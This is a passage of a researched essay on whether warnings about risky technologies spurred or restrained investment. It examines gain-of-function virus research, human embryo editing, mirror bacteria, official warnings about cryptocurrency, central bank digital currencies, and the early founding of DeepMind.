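Health officials who warned about pandemic influenza helped win money for research on flu viruses, and some of that research alarmed other scientists. In 2011 two groups with American government funding made H5N1, a bird flu virus, able to spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape and start the kind of pandemic that health officials had warned about. Biologists have since also called for a halt to editing human embryos that will become babies and to building bacteria from mirror-image molecules. Asilomar was the obvious model in all three cases, and the critics wanted less of the work, at least for a time.

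### Virus research and the government's money

Gain-of-function research gives an infectious agent a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, it is meant to help scientists predict how viruses will evolve and prepare vaccines. The flu researchers were therefore responding to a warning themselves. They worried that H5N1 might become transmissible in nature, so they made a transmissible version to study. This resembles cases in which people worried about a technology began working on it themselves. If a warning attracted money to this research, it was the earlier one about natural pandemics.

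The critics' warning slowed the work. Early in 2012, flu scientists agreed to voluntarily pause the H5N1 experiments, and the moratorium lasted about a year (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*).

The American government acted later, in October 2014, after a run of accidents at government laboratories. It paused new funding for certain experiments with influenza and with the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) gives these safety incidents as the reason. Some scientists had publicly called for a halt that July, but they cited the accidents too.

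The pause affected 21 projects already under way, according to the NIH's director in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Ten of them received exemptions over the following years. NIH ended the pause after three years and two months with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such proposals. By early 2019 the government had approved new work by both of the groups behind the 2011 experiments. As after Asilomar, rules allowed the research to resume, but the government had already been paying for it before the dispute, so funding recovered rather than accelerated.

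A broader cut followed the Covid-19 pandemic, which some people suspected had begun with an altered virus. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The NIH then ended its support for some foreign projects and suspended all others that met the order's definition. It suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a *Science* report that Huxiu published in Chinese as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Scientists do not usually expect tuberculosis to cause a dangerous outbreak, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Some of the other projects studied antibodies without using viruses directly. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards and noted that an NIH official had flagged another 172 awards, across all subjects,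 for possible suspension.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) turned the order into detailed rules that July. It applies to any harmful microbe or toxin rather than a fixed list, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The 2025 suspensions continue until agencies issue their own guidance and set up a new review system. The funding ban does not cover privately funded research, though officials are considering how to control it.

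Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had argued for stricter controls, thought the effect of the new rules could range from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology wrote in July 2025 that the suspensions threatened to drive researchers away, so the field may lose people as well as money.

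The warnings alone produced a one-year voluntary halt by scientists. The government cut off funding in 2014, after accidents, and in 2025, after the Covid-19 pandemic. Critics had spent years describing the experiments they feared, so they probably still influenced which ones officials stopped. Even without the critics, the pandemic would probably have led to some controls. There is little sign that private funders took over the suspended projects, which offered them nothing to sell.

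### Edited embryos

A person who grows from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. By 2015 a cheap method called CRISPR had made editing embryos a practical possibility. That March a group that included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, two of the organisers of Asilomar, wrote in *Science* that nobody should try to make edited babies while scientists and the public were still discussing the risks. In December an international summit said it would be irresponsible to try until the method was safe and had broad public support. The same month, Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it, and has renewed the ban since.

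The calls did not stop He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in November 2018 that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies, twin girls. He served three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including two of CRISPR's developers, wrote in *Nature* to propose a worldwide moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. It would last about five years, after which each country could decide for itself under certain conditions.

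Six years later, American companies were openly pursuing the idea. The best funded is Preventive, which the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington founded in San Francisco in 2025. It has raised about $30 million to study whether editing embryos can prevent severe inherited diseases. Particle.news' *Altman and Armstrong Back Embryo-Editing Startup Preventive*, a summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase as early investors. Altman's husband, Oliver Mulherin, said he had led the couple's investment. Harrington has said the technique could become one of the most important health technologies of the age if it proves safe.

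Two other companies have already closed. Bootstrap Bio, in California, wanted to remove inherited diseases or enhance traits, and some of its early investors favoured higher birth rates, as Alexander and Swetlitz (2025) reported for Bloomberg. It ceased operations in late 2025. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, wanted to end genetic disease, but shut down soon after announcing its scientific advisers in October 2025. Its co-founder Cathy Tie blamed a conflict between the founders. According to WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*, the company also went by Manhattan Project, the name of the programme that built the first atomic bombs.

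The calls for restraint seem to have delayed companies' entry into the field, since the American ban is a legal obstacle and the companies appeared ten years after the first calls. It is harder to show that the warnings caused them to enter. The companies said they wanted to prevent disease or, in Bootstrap Bio's case, possibly to enhance traits as well, and their founders could have had either aim without hearing any warning. Editing methods had also improved in the meantime. News of the Chinese births may have drawn some people in, but the births caused a scandal and also showed that edited embryos could be brought to term, so their influence cannot simply be credited to the warnings. Without the calls for restraint, Congress would have had less reason to act, and companies might well have started sooner.

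Preventive also emphasises laboratory research and plans to publish its results. This may be a response to the critics and could make the company more acceptable to cautious investors. If so, the warnings had more effect on how investors entered the field than on whether they entered it.

### Why 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its DNA from one form and its proteins almost entirely from one form of amino acid. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout.

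In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, remembered that everybody thought the idea was "cool" (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). The foundation gave $3 million for work on mirror cells that year (McCarty and Moorhouse, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*). Chinese and German government bodies also funded mirror biology.

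Chemists at Purdue University had already pointed out in 1992 that an escaped mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life, and *Wired* had described a similar danger in 2010. Few biologists took either warning seriously, because mirror organisms seemed so far off. The warnings did not prevent the 2019 grant, and there is no sign that they inspired it. Histories of famous warnings tend to leave out ignored ones like these.

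Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to study the danger with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. In February 2022 he explained his fears to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the ecologists and immunologists he asked. A larger group then spent months trying to disprove the idea. One member, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had shared the 2019 grant and was embarrassed that she had not seen the risk, and Glass felt ill when he realised where his last twenty years of work might lead.

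The scientists warned governments privately before they warned the public. In the second half of 2024 they briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the two main American funders of biology, the United Nations, and the British and Singaporean governments.

Their public warning appeared in *Science* that December. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop mirror bacteria, which could then spread and kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. They judged that the ability to create such organisms was at least a decade away and that the benefits would be limited. They asked funders not to support any attempt to create them, but wanted no new restrictions on most research into individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and might make useful drugs.

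The scientists who published the warning knew it might attract interest in mirror bacteria, and they said so in the long technical report that accompanied the article. They published partly because well-meaning, publicly funded scientists were already working towards mirror bacteria and could not avoid a danger they didn't know about. They also thought the disclosure would give little near-term help to anyone who wanted to cause harm. Creating mirror bacteria within ten years would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, with many skilled people and a large budget. Publishing early gave governments time to add controls while the work was still that difficult.

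This reasoning suits a technology that only large, mostly well-meaning institutions could build, but it would be much weaker for a weapon that a few people could make now. Emphasizing how hard mirror bacteria would be to make also makes the warning safer than the American claims, noticed by al-Zawahiri in 1999, that biological weapons were easy to make. George Church, a Harvard geneticist and one of the 38 authors, was less careful. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes him saying that "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous" could already start from what scientists had published.

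### What funders and researchers have done since

Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health in the first half of 2025 that, to their knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In July 2026, the science writer Tom Ireland wrote in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that he also knew of no group attempting it. A secret project could exist without their knowledge.

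Institutions have responded quickly:

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Nearly 100 researchers, funders and officials sign a statement after a meeting at Asilomar: nobody should create mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks |
| By mid-2025 | The US National Academies begin an independent study |
| By April 2026 | UNESCO recommends a precautionary global moratorium; the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other philanthropies say they will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe |
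| March 2026 | The UN's scientific advisory board warns that the ability to create mirror life is growing |
| July 2026 | The US government bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms |

The American rule is the most concrete of these, though it is a footnote in the policy on dangerous gain-of-function research. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, according to the *Science* report in Huxiu.

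The warning did attract some investment, which went into protection. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, and the Sloan Foundation are among the funders of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that studies the risk and how to address it. Its director, James Smith, said in an interview recorded in November 2025 that fewer than ten people worked on the problem full time. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) described research on how to detect mirror organisms. Adamala and colleagues had suggested this kind of research, which does not require building a mirror organism.

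How much research the warning stopped is uncertain. The best evidence comes from scientists such as Adamala and Glass, who turned against a project they had wanted to pursue. Other synthetic biologists wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they rarely call for bans and strongly defend research freedom. All these scientists were speaking against their professional interests, which makes their change of mind credible. But the field was small, and the most recent public projects that Ireland mentions date from 2019. Some might have ended by now without the warning.

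Work on the parts of a mirror cell also continues. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China wants to develop mirror ribosomes, which would make mirror proteins as ordinary ribosomes make natural ones. Adamala would stop before mirror ribosomes because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu thinks a living cell is far beyond present science and that a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that harm from mirror organisms was "about position 382 on my list" of dangers to humanity. If Zhu and Ellington are right about the difficulty, few people would have tried to build mirror bacteria in the 2020s even if nobody had objected.

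### What might explain the restraint

| | Virus research | Edited embryos | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term product | Knowledge that might help with vaccines | A treatment that parents might buy | None |
| Main funders | Governments | Private investors, since 2025 | A few government agencies |
| Timing of the main warning | After the disputed experiments | Before the first births, with the method already in use | At least a decade before anyone could succeed |
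| Did the warners do the work? | Flu researchers joined the 2012 halt, but many critics worked in other fields | Some had developed the editing method | Several had wanted to build mirror bacteria |
| Result so far | Repeated halts, with a return to funding in between | A long delay, one set of births announced in defiance, then companies | No known attempt |

Asilomar suggests that an early warning from the scientists who would do the work is not enough to hold back investment. The Berg letter was such a warning, yet Genentech opened less than two years later. Insulin was already an obvious product, and a venture capitalist could start the company with $100,000.

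Mirror bacteria offer investors much less. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate that creating them would take ten to thirty years and about $500 million, nearly seventeen times what Preventive has raised. With so few likely funders, a few refusals can stop the work. The cost and the lack of a product probably explain more of the restraint than the scientists' virtue, though the cases differ in too many ways to separate the causes.

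Those conditions could change. The UN board expects further progress on mirror molecules to make a mirror organism cheaper to build and to enable more people to try. Glass told Noema that he could imagine a drug company one day promising to build mirror life safely and keep it contained.

The record also covers only two years. Nobody had announced an edited baby two years after the 2015 calls for restraint, but an announcement came from China twenty months later. If mirror bacteria are at least a decade away, we would expect roughly the same two years without a known attempt even if the warning had no effect.

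## Cryptocurrency: what official warnings did to prices and to central banks

Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, has traded on exchanges since 2010, so economists can see within hours how buyers react to an official warning, which they can't do for edited embryos or mirror bacteria. A cryptocurrency is a digital token whose owners rely on a shared record of transactions instead of a bank. Bitcoin's record is updated on computers run by miners, who earn new coins for the work.

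Most official warnings about cryptocurrency have been public and fairly modest. They usually said that people might lose their money or that criminals would benefit, and seldom that the technology would remake the world. In March 2022 the Central Bank of Ireland called these assets "highly risky and speculative" and warned about misleading advertisements, as Silicon Republic reported. The bank's governor later compared them to a Ponzi scheme, according to the Irish Examiner's *Crypto popularity growing among young investors despite continued warnings from Central Bank*. Comparing cryptocurrency to a fraud is unlikely to persuade investors that it works and matters. Warnings about criminals are different, because they imply that people can use the tokens as money.

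A higher price makes mining more profitable and helps founders raise money. Price is therefore a reasonable first place to look for signs that investment accelerated, although a higher price is not itself investment in the technology.

### What 151 announcements did to the price

The most careful evidence comes from *Regulating cryptocurrencies* (2018), by Auer and Claessens, two economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. They collected 151 announcements by governments, regulators and central banks that Reuters reported between January 2015 and June 2018. Following Reuters' interpretation, they scored each one +1 if it pointed to tougher regulation and −1 if it pointed to looser regulation.

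They divided the regulatory news into three groups: the legal status of cryptocurrencies, rules for exchanges and against money laundering, and links with banks and regulated markets. They put general warnings in a separate category, scored +1 when officials raised the level of concern and −1 when they reduced it. General warnings were the most common kind of announcement in the sample.

Bitcoin's price reacted strongly to news about regulation. Over the 24 hours around an announcement, its average return was +1.52 percent for favourable news and −3.12 percent for unfavourable news. These averages exclude general warnings. In March 2017 the price dropped 16 percent in the five minutes around an American regulator's refusal to allow a bitcoin fund on a stock exchange. Prices often began to move several hours before Reuters published, which suggests that news was leaking. The economists therefore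 also measured returns from two days before each announcement to eight days after it. The table gives the results from *Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News* (Auer and Claessens, 2020), a minor update of the study.

| Type of news | Estimated ten-day effect on bitcoin's price | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable news about legal status | +17.3% | 3.5 |
| Tougher rules on exchanges or money laundering | −7.7% | 2.1 |
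| Tighter limits on links with banks and markets | −5.8% | 1.8 |
| A general warning that raised concern | −1.1% | 1.5 |

The first three effects are statistically significant, but the effect of warnings is not. The estimate of −1.1 percent, plus or minus two standard errors, gives a range from a fall of about 4 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the study's 1,272 days have overlapping ten-day windows and so are not independent observations. Still, a typical warning is unlikely to have pushed the price up much. In a column about their results, Auer and Claessens concluded that "moral suasion alone" does not seem to restrain speculation.

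### Why a flat price might hide new interest

A warning could draw people in without changing the price. If cautious holders respond by selling a thousand coins and curious newcomers buy them, the price may hardly move even though more people have heard of bitcoin. Traders may also have expected many of the warnings. And an average over dozens of warnings could hide a large response to one that reached people who knew nothing about cryptocurrency.

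Auer and Claessens found that the number of bitcoin addresses holding money, a rough guide to the number of users, tended to fall after news of stricter regulation. But their test used only the three groups of regulatory news and left out general warnings, so it cannot show whether warnings attracted users. Internet searches would be a more direct measure of interest, but *The link between Bitcoin and Google Trends attention* (2021) reports that searches and prices help to predict each other. A jump in searches after a warning might therefore be a response to a price change that week.

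Kaplan, Polyzos and Tercero-Lucas (2025), in *Crypto Listens*, studied the tone of 6,637 speeches by central bankers in 62 countries from 2013 to 2024. When the speeches became more fearful, cryptocurrency returns rose slightly at first, fell sharply in the third week and were clearly lower by the eighth. The initial rise is weak evidence that warnings about cryptocurrency attract buyers, because the speeches covered everything central bankers talk about, including inflation and bank failures. The economists suggest that frightened investors may have been leaving traditional assets.

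Statements about interest rates also affect bitcoin. According to *Is Bitcoin A Hedge Against Central Banking?* (2026), expectations of higher American rates lowered bitcoin's returns even when the central bank had left rates unchanged. Traders seem to pay attention when officials discuss actions they are likely to take.

*Do Cryptocurrency Markets Differentiate Infrastructure from Regulatory Shocks?* (Farzulla, 2026) corrects an earlier result and gives reason to be careful with all such findings. Across 50 events from 2019 to 2025, six cryptocurrencies lost an average of 9.3 percent around regulatory news and 0.6 percent around technical news such as hacks and exchange failures, but the sample was too small to distinguish the difference from chance. An earlier version had reported a highly significant difference in how much the two kinds of news shook prices. It had treated the six currencies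 as independent evidence, although they usually rise and fall together.

Experiments avoid these difficulties with prices by testing people's reactions directly. *Mitigating Vulnerability* (Us-Salam, 2025) reports a randomised trial for Ireland's central bank, in which volunteers saw cryptocurrency advertisements with or without risk warnings. The basic warning improved understanding of the risks by 5 percent, and placing it after the information about past returns raised the improvement to 12 percent. The people who responded followed cryptocurrency on social media but had not yet bought any. Previous investors did not respond. The warning therefore worked, though weakly, on the people it might have been expected to lure in, but the trial measured what they understood rather than what they later bought.

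*Cryptoasset Regulation and Consumer Decision-Making* (Belton, Sheth and colleagues, 2025), a study by the British regulator, tested the effect of rules by giving 10,817 people an imaginary £1,000 each to invest. Participants who read that cryptocurrency was unregulated put an average of £137.16 into bitcoin. Those who read that it was regulated put in £11.92 to £17.56 more, an increase of roughly 9 to 13 percent, and many of them wrongly believed they had protections that the rules did not provide. This is the clearest experimental evidence in any of the cases so far that rules can make a risky technology more acceptable to investors, although nobody was risking real money.

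The market's recent growth fits that result better than it fits the idea that warnings attract investors. In a 2025 review of risks to the financial system, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) warned that a crash could spread losses, and named American exchange-traded bitcoin products as a major reason for bitcoin's growth. By then American regulators had approved the kind of fund they had refused in 2017. When the total value of cryptocurrencies passed $4 trillion in July 2025, the ECB attributed this to friendlier regulation and investors' growing interest, according to RE+D magazine's *ECB flags growing concerns about market overheating* (2025). Despite the friendlier rules, bitcoin's price fell 44 percent in the year to June 2026, to about $61,500 (Fortune, *Price of Bitcoin for June 10, 2026*, 2026).

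### Silk Road, June 2011

People who think warnings advertised bitcoin often point to its first famous price surge. On 1 June 2011 the news site Gawker published a story about Silk Road, a website where people bought illegal drugs with bitcoin. Four days later two American senators, Charles Schumer and Joe Manchin, said they had asked the Justice Department and the Drug Enforcement Administration to shut the site down (Gormley 2011, *Senators target Internet narcotics*).

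The senators' letter barely mentioned bitcoin, according to American Banker's *Senators Seek To Shut Down Silk Road Site*. But at a press conference Schumer called bitcoin "an online form of money laundering", and Reuters reported in a headline that senators wanted a crackdown on the currency. The Technology Liberation Front (2011), a blog on technology policy, quoted both.

| Date in 2011 | Price of one bitcoin | Event |
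|---|---|---|
| 1 May | $3.03 | |
| 1 June | $9.57 | Gawker publishes its story |
| 2 June | Passes $10 | |
| By 4 June | Passes $15 | |
| 5 June | | The senators announce their demand |
| 8 June | $31.91 at its highest | |
| 17 June | About $19 | |
| 1 July | $15.40 | |
| 1 December | $3.06 | |

The first-of-month prices, from Webster's *Bitcoin Price in 2011*, show that the price had already tripled in May. Growth at that rate, nearly 4 percent a day, would have taken bitcoin to about $12 on 8 June. The actual peak was more than two and a half times as high, so something unusual probably happened that week. But the same trend would have produced a price of about $29 on 1 July, nearly double the real one. Bitcoin Magazine's *Anniversary of the Great Bubble of 2011* (2012) reports that the price crashed to $10.25 after the peak and then declined for months. A hacker also briefly drove it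 below one cent on 19 June by selling a huge number of coins on Mt. Gox, the main exchange, according to Blockworks' *When ‘George Clooney’ crashed bitcoin to below $0.01*. Prices after that date are therefore a poor guide to the effect of the publicity.

The senators' demand was closer to a warning than Gawker's story, which was journalism about a drug market. The price had already passed $15 before the senators spoke. Their demand may have contributed to the doubling over the next three days, but so may continuing publicity from the story and buyers who saw the price rising. Roberts (2011) wrote in *The Clock is Ticking on Bitcoin* later that month that most people had never heard of bitcoin until a few weeks earlier, and credited Gawker with bringing it into the mainstream.

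The drug market also drove demand for bitcoin. The journalist Nathaniel Popper describes how two libertarian radio hosts in New Hampshire were unimpressed by bitcoin until they discovered Silk Road in March 2011, when one of them called it a possible "killer application". Roger Ver, an entrepreneur in Tokyo, heard a recording of the programme about a month later and was so excited that he read about bitcoin for days and ended up in hospital. His purchases then raised the price from $1.89 to $3.30 in three days. The price slipped when Silk Road went offline for a few days in mid-May and recovered when the site returned. The radio hosts saw an illegal use as proof that the technology worked, and they recommended it rather than warning anybody.

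Popper, in *The true history of Bitcoin's seedy ties to Silk Road*, adds that many programmers who later became important in bitcoin, and who had little interest in buying drugs, first heard of it in early June 2011. Their arrival matters more than the price, which was back to its May level by December, because skilled people were the investment bitcoin most needed. This account rests on their memories, though, and Popper connects their discovery with the Gawker story, so most of them would probably have heard about bitcoin that month without the senators.

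### The Senate hearing of November 2013

The FBI closed Silk Road and arrested its founder in October 2013. Traders sold bitcoin on the news, but the price soon recovered and then climbed rapidly. On 18 November a Senate committee held a hearing on virtual currencies titled "Beyond the Silk Road" (*Statement of Mythili Raman*, the Justice Department's testimony). Bitcoin cost about $200 at the start of that month, about $490 the day before the hearing, and around $700 at the end of the day of the hearing.

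Although the hearing was named after a drug market, which made it sound like a warning, the officials who testified also said that virtual currencies had legitimate uses. Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, had written to the committee that they "may hold long-term promise". Buyers who had feared a crackdown had reason to be relieved. If the hearing raised the price, reassurance is a better explanation than alarm, and it fits Auer and Claessens's later findings on favourable legal news.

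Even the reassurance explains only part of the rise. The price had been growing by about 5.5 percent a day, which would have taken it to roughly $515 on the day of the hearing and $545 the day after. It was about $185 above that trend on the day of the hearing, but fell back the next day to about $585, only $40 above. Buying was also heavy in China, where the exchange BTC China had become one of the busiest in the world. Neil Gandal and three other researchers later examined leaked records from Mt. Gox and concluded that suspicious trading there had probably caused the jump from about $150 to over $1,000 that autumn. The boom would very likely have happened on almost the same dates without the hearing.

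### China's bans

The boom ended after 5 December 2013, when China's central bank and other agencies warned the public about bitcoin and, in the same notice, barred banks and payment companies from dealing in it. The price fell from about $1,150 to about $700 in three days. Given the null result for general warnings, it is reasonable to attribute most of the fall to the ban rather than the warning.

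Three years later, in January 2017, Chinese officials reported "hidden risks" at one of the country's exchanges, and in February the central bank told exchanges that it might close any that broke the rules. Auer and Claessens found that trading shifted massively towards other Asian currencies. Some of that shift may not have been real, because China's largest exchanges introduced fees in late January. Trading on them had previously been free, which allowed traders to inflate their volume by trading back and forth. A study by Feinstein and Werbach, which Farzulla cites, found no systematic movement of trading between countries after regulatory announcements.

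In September 2017 China ended domestic trading on its cryptocurrency exchanges and banned companies from raising money by selling new tokens. The yuan's share of world bitcoin trading, once over 90 percent by official figures, fell to less than 1 percent. Bitcoin still rose to nearly $20,000 that December, as buyers elsewhere more than replaced the Chinese ones. Officials in Ireland and Britain warned people about cryptocurrency for years while ownership mostly grew. British ownership rose from 4 percent of adults in 2020 to 12 percent in 2024, then fell to 8 percent in 2025.

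Mining is the clearest guide to what happened to real investment, because miners have to buy machines and find electricity for them. In May 2021 China's government announced a crackdown on mining. Researchers at Cambridge University estimated that the country had about 46 percent of the world's bitcoin mining power that April and, officially, almost none by July. The network's total power fell by about half, but miners shipped their machines abroad, especially to the United States, and it had recovered by the end of the year. Some miners kept working secretly in China, whose share was back up to about a fifth by early 2022.

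The ban therefore moved a great deal of investment out of China and reduced the world total for about six months. It affected where mining took place far more than any warning appears to have, though one country could not stop a business whose equipment is easy to ship abroad.

### Libra and the central banks' own currencies

In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a planned digital currency backed by a reserve of ordinary currencies and government bonds. Officials found it far more alarming than bitcoin because more than two billion people used Facebook. In September Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, said he could not allow Libra to develop in Europe because it threatened governments' control over money. He was warning that a private currency might succeed, whereas most warnings about bitcoin were about buyers losing money if it failed.

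Official alarm hurt Libra. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard withdrew from the project in October 2019, while regulators and members of Congress were pressing its backers, and Facebook's partners sold what remained of it in early 2022 without launching a currency. Auer and Claessens treat Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to Congress that October as an exception to their finding on general warnings, because it moved the price of bitcoin despite containing no specific regulatory decision. Any effect is hard to trace beyond a day or two because bitcoin's price jumped later that week, after China's president, Xi Jinping, praised the technology behind it.

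Meanwhile, central banks became more interested in issuing their own digital currencies. These would be official money in electronic form, available to the public or only to banks, and would not have to use bitcoin's technology. In March 2019 Agustín Carstens, the head of the BIS, said that research had so far not produced a convincing case for them. At the end of June, less than two weeks after Facebook announced Libra, he said that central banks might have to provide them sooner than expected. Benoît Cœuré, a member of the European Central Bank's board, called Libra a wake-up call. Both men said at the time that they were concerned about Libra or the private competition it represented.

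The BIS asks central banks every year whether they are working on a digital currency. About 65 banks took part in each early survey, and more than 80 in the later ones.

| Year of survey | Central banks working on a digital currency |
|---|---|
| 2017 | About 65% |
| 2018 | 70% |
| 2019 | 80% |
| 2020 | 86% |
| 2021 | 90% |
| 2022 | 93% |
| 2023 | 94% |
| 2024 | 91% |

The share of central banks working on a digital currency rose by ten percentage points in the year Libra was announced, compared with five the year before. The extra five points amount to about three central banks, and the group of banks surveyed changed slightly each year. The share also doesn't reflect how many researchers each bank employed on the work. The survey for 2021 is more informative about the banks' reasons. The BIS reported that the Covid-19 pandemic and the arrival of privately issued digital currencies had both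 accelerated the work, especially in rich countries.

China's central bank began researching a digital currency in 2014, five years before Libra, and Sweden began its own project in 2017 because people were giving up cash. In July 2019 a senior official at China's central bank publicly worried that a currency tied closely to the dollar would strengthen American power. China began public trials in April 2020, and Libra may have brought them forward by some months. Zuckerberg made the reverse argument to Congress, saying that China would soon launch a similar currency and that America needed to innovate.

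Facebook's announcement of Libra explains central banks' fear of a rival much better than officials' warnings do. The plan was public, it had powerful backers, and every central bank could judge the threat for itself. If Le Maire and the others had kept quiet, central banks would have had almost the same reasons to hurry, and perhaps more, since Libra might have launched. Au (2025) argues that the European Central Bank's attitude to cryptocurrency came from a wish to protect its legitimacy and its control over money. The same motives could explain both its warnings and its work on a digital euro. Fabio Panetta, then a member of its board, condemned the "lawless frenzy" of cryptocurrency in a speech while the bank was studying a currency of its own, as Blockworks reported in *‘Lawless’ Crypto Industry Needs Harsh Regulation, European Central Bank Exec Says*.

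That effort has produced few working currencies. The Bahamas, Nigeria and Jamaica launched theirs between 2020 and 2022, mainly to give more people access to payments, but they have few users. China has by far the largest project, and since January 2026 banks there have paid interest on digital yuan, partly to make it more attractive. In the United States, President Trump barred federal agencies from creating a digital dollar in January 2025 and signed a law that July letting private companies issue dollar-backed tokens under federal rules. Officials at the European Central Bank cited American support for such tokens as a reason to press on with the digital euro. In October 2025 the bank said it aimed to be ready to issue the currency in 2029, a decade after Libra, if European lawmakers approved it in 2026.

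## The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

Some of the people who warned that AI might end humanity also founded or funded companies to build it. The two most important are DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015. Talks, blog posts and emails from the time record many of the founders' and investors' reasons, so this history relies less on memory than most accounts of start-ups do.

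### What DeepMind's founders wanted

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, was interested in building general AI from early in his career. Around 2000 he worked in New York for Webmind, a start-up run by the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to bring about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, as soon as possible. Over the next few years he came to see superintelligence mainly as a danger.

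Legg took the danger seriously too, and ended his 2008 doctoral thesis by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) summarises a talk Legg gave to about 50 people in London on 31 October 2009. Legg expected that by the early 2020s researchers would understand how the brain learns from rewards, and that many groups would be working on brain-like AGI. He expected the most promising groups to get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktop machines of the day. On his last slide, he predicted that there would still be no practical theory of how to make such a system safe.

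He still argued for building it. In 2009 he criticised the Singularity Institute for relying on a single, centrally planned design that could be proved safe, which he compared to betting on one horse. He would have preferred to finance several promising teams and concentrate on safety once one made serious progress. In a 2011 interview, after DeepMind had started, he added that nobody could make an AGI safe without some idea of how it would work. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", but he also worried that warnings could backfire, because large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

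Legg is therefore an example of a worried person entering the field, but the worry probably did not bring him there. It seems to have given him a reason to continue work he already wanted to do.

Demis Hassabis's ambition is much better documented than any early worry. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* reports that Hassabis, a chess prodigy, told a Japanese board-game master in 1997 that he would one day write a program to beat the best human Go player. A friend from Cambridge recalled that at 20 Hassabis already had a plan for what he needed to do before working on AI. He ran a video-game studio until 2005 and then took a doctorate in neuroscience to learn how the brain handles concepts. He met Legg at University College London.

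### Yudkowsky, Thiel and the first £2 million

In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, an annual conference that Yudkowsky had helped to found and the billionaire Peter Thiel paid for. According to Hodson, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Thiel. *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, says that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel. LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, also records that Hassabis met Thiel through the conference.

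DeepMind raised £2 million in its first round. Thiel provided £1.4 million of it, or 70 percent, after an introduction by a man who feared AGI. Thiel, however, had said at the 2009 summit that his biggest fear was that the Singularity, the runaway improvement of machine intelligence, would take too long to arrive. According to Mallaby, Thiel invested because he liked contrarian bets, and AGI was a very contrarian one in 2010.

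Yudkowsky helped Hassabis by introducing him to Thiel, not by warning about AI. The summit brought together people who hoped for superintelligence and people who feared it, and Hodson thought that the titles of the 2010 talks, such as "AI against Aging", leaned towards hope. If nobody had warned about AI, and Yudkowsky had never come to see it as dangerous, he would probably have kept organising enthusiasts and might still have introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis would have had to find another way to Thiel, or another investor, if Yudkowsky had done something else with his life.

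Without an introduction, DeepMind might have taken a while to find investors. Goertzel had been trying to build AGI for years and was still explaining on his blog what a small, properly funded team could do. In 2010, few investors would listen to a company that said it was building AGI, so a good introduction mattered more then than it would have in 2013.

### Investors who wanted to keep watch

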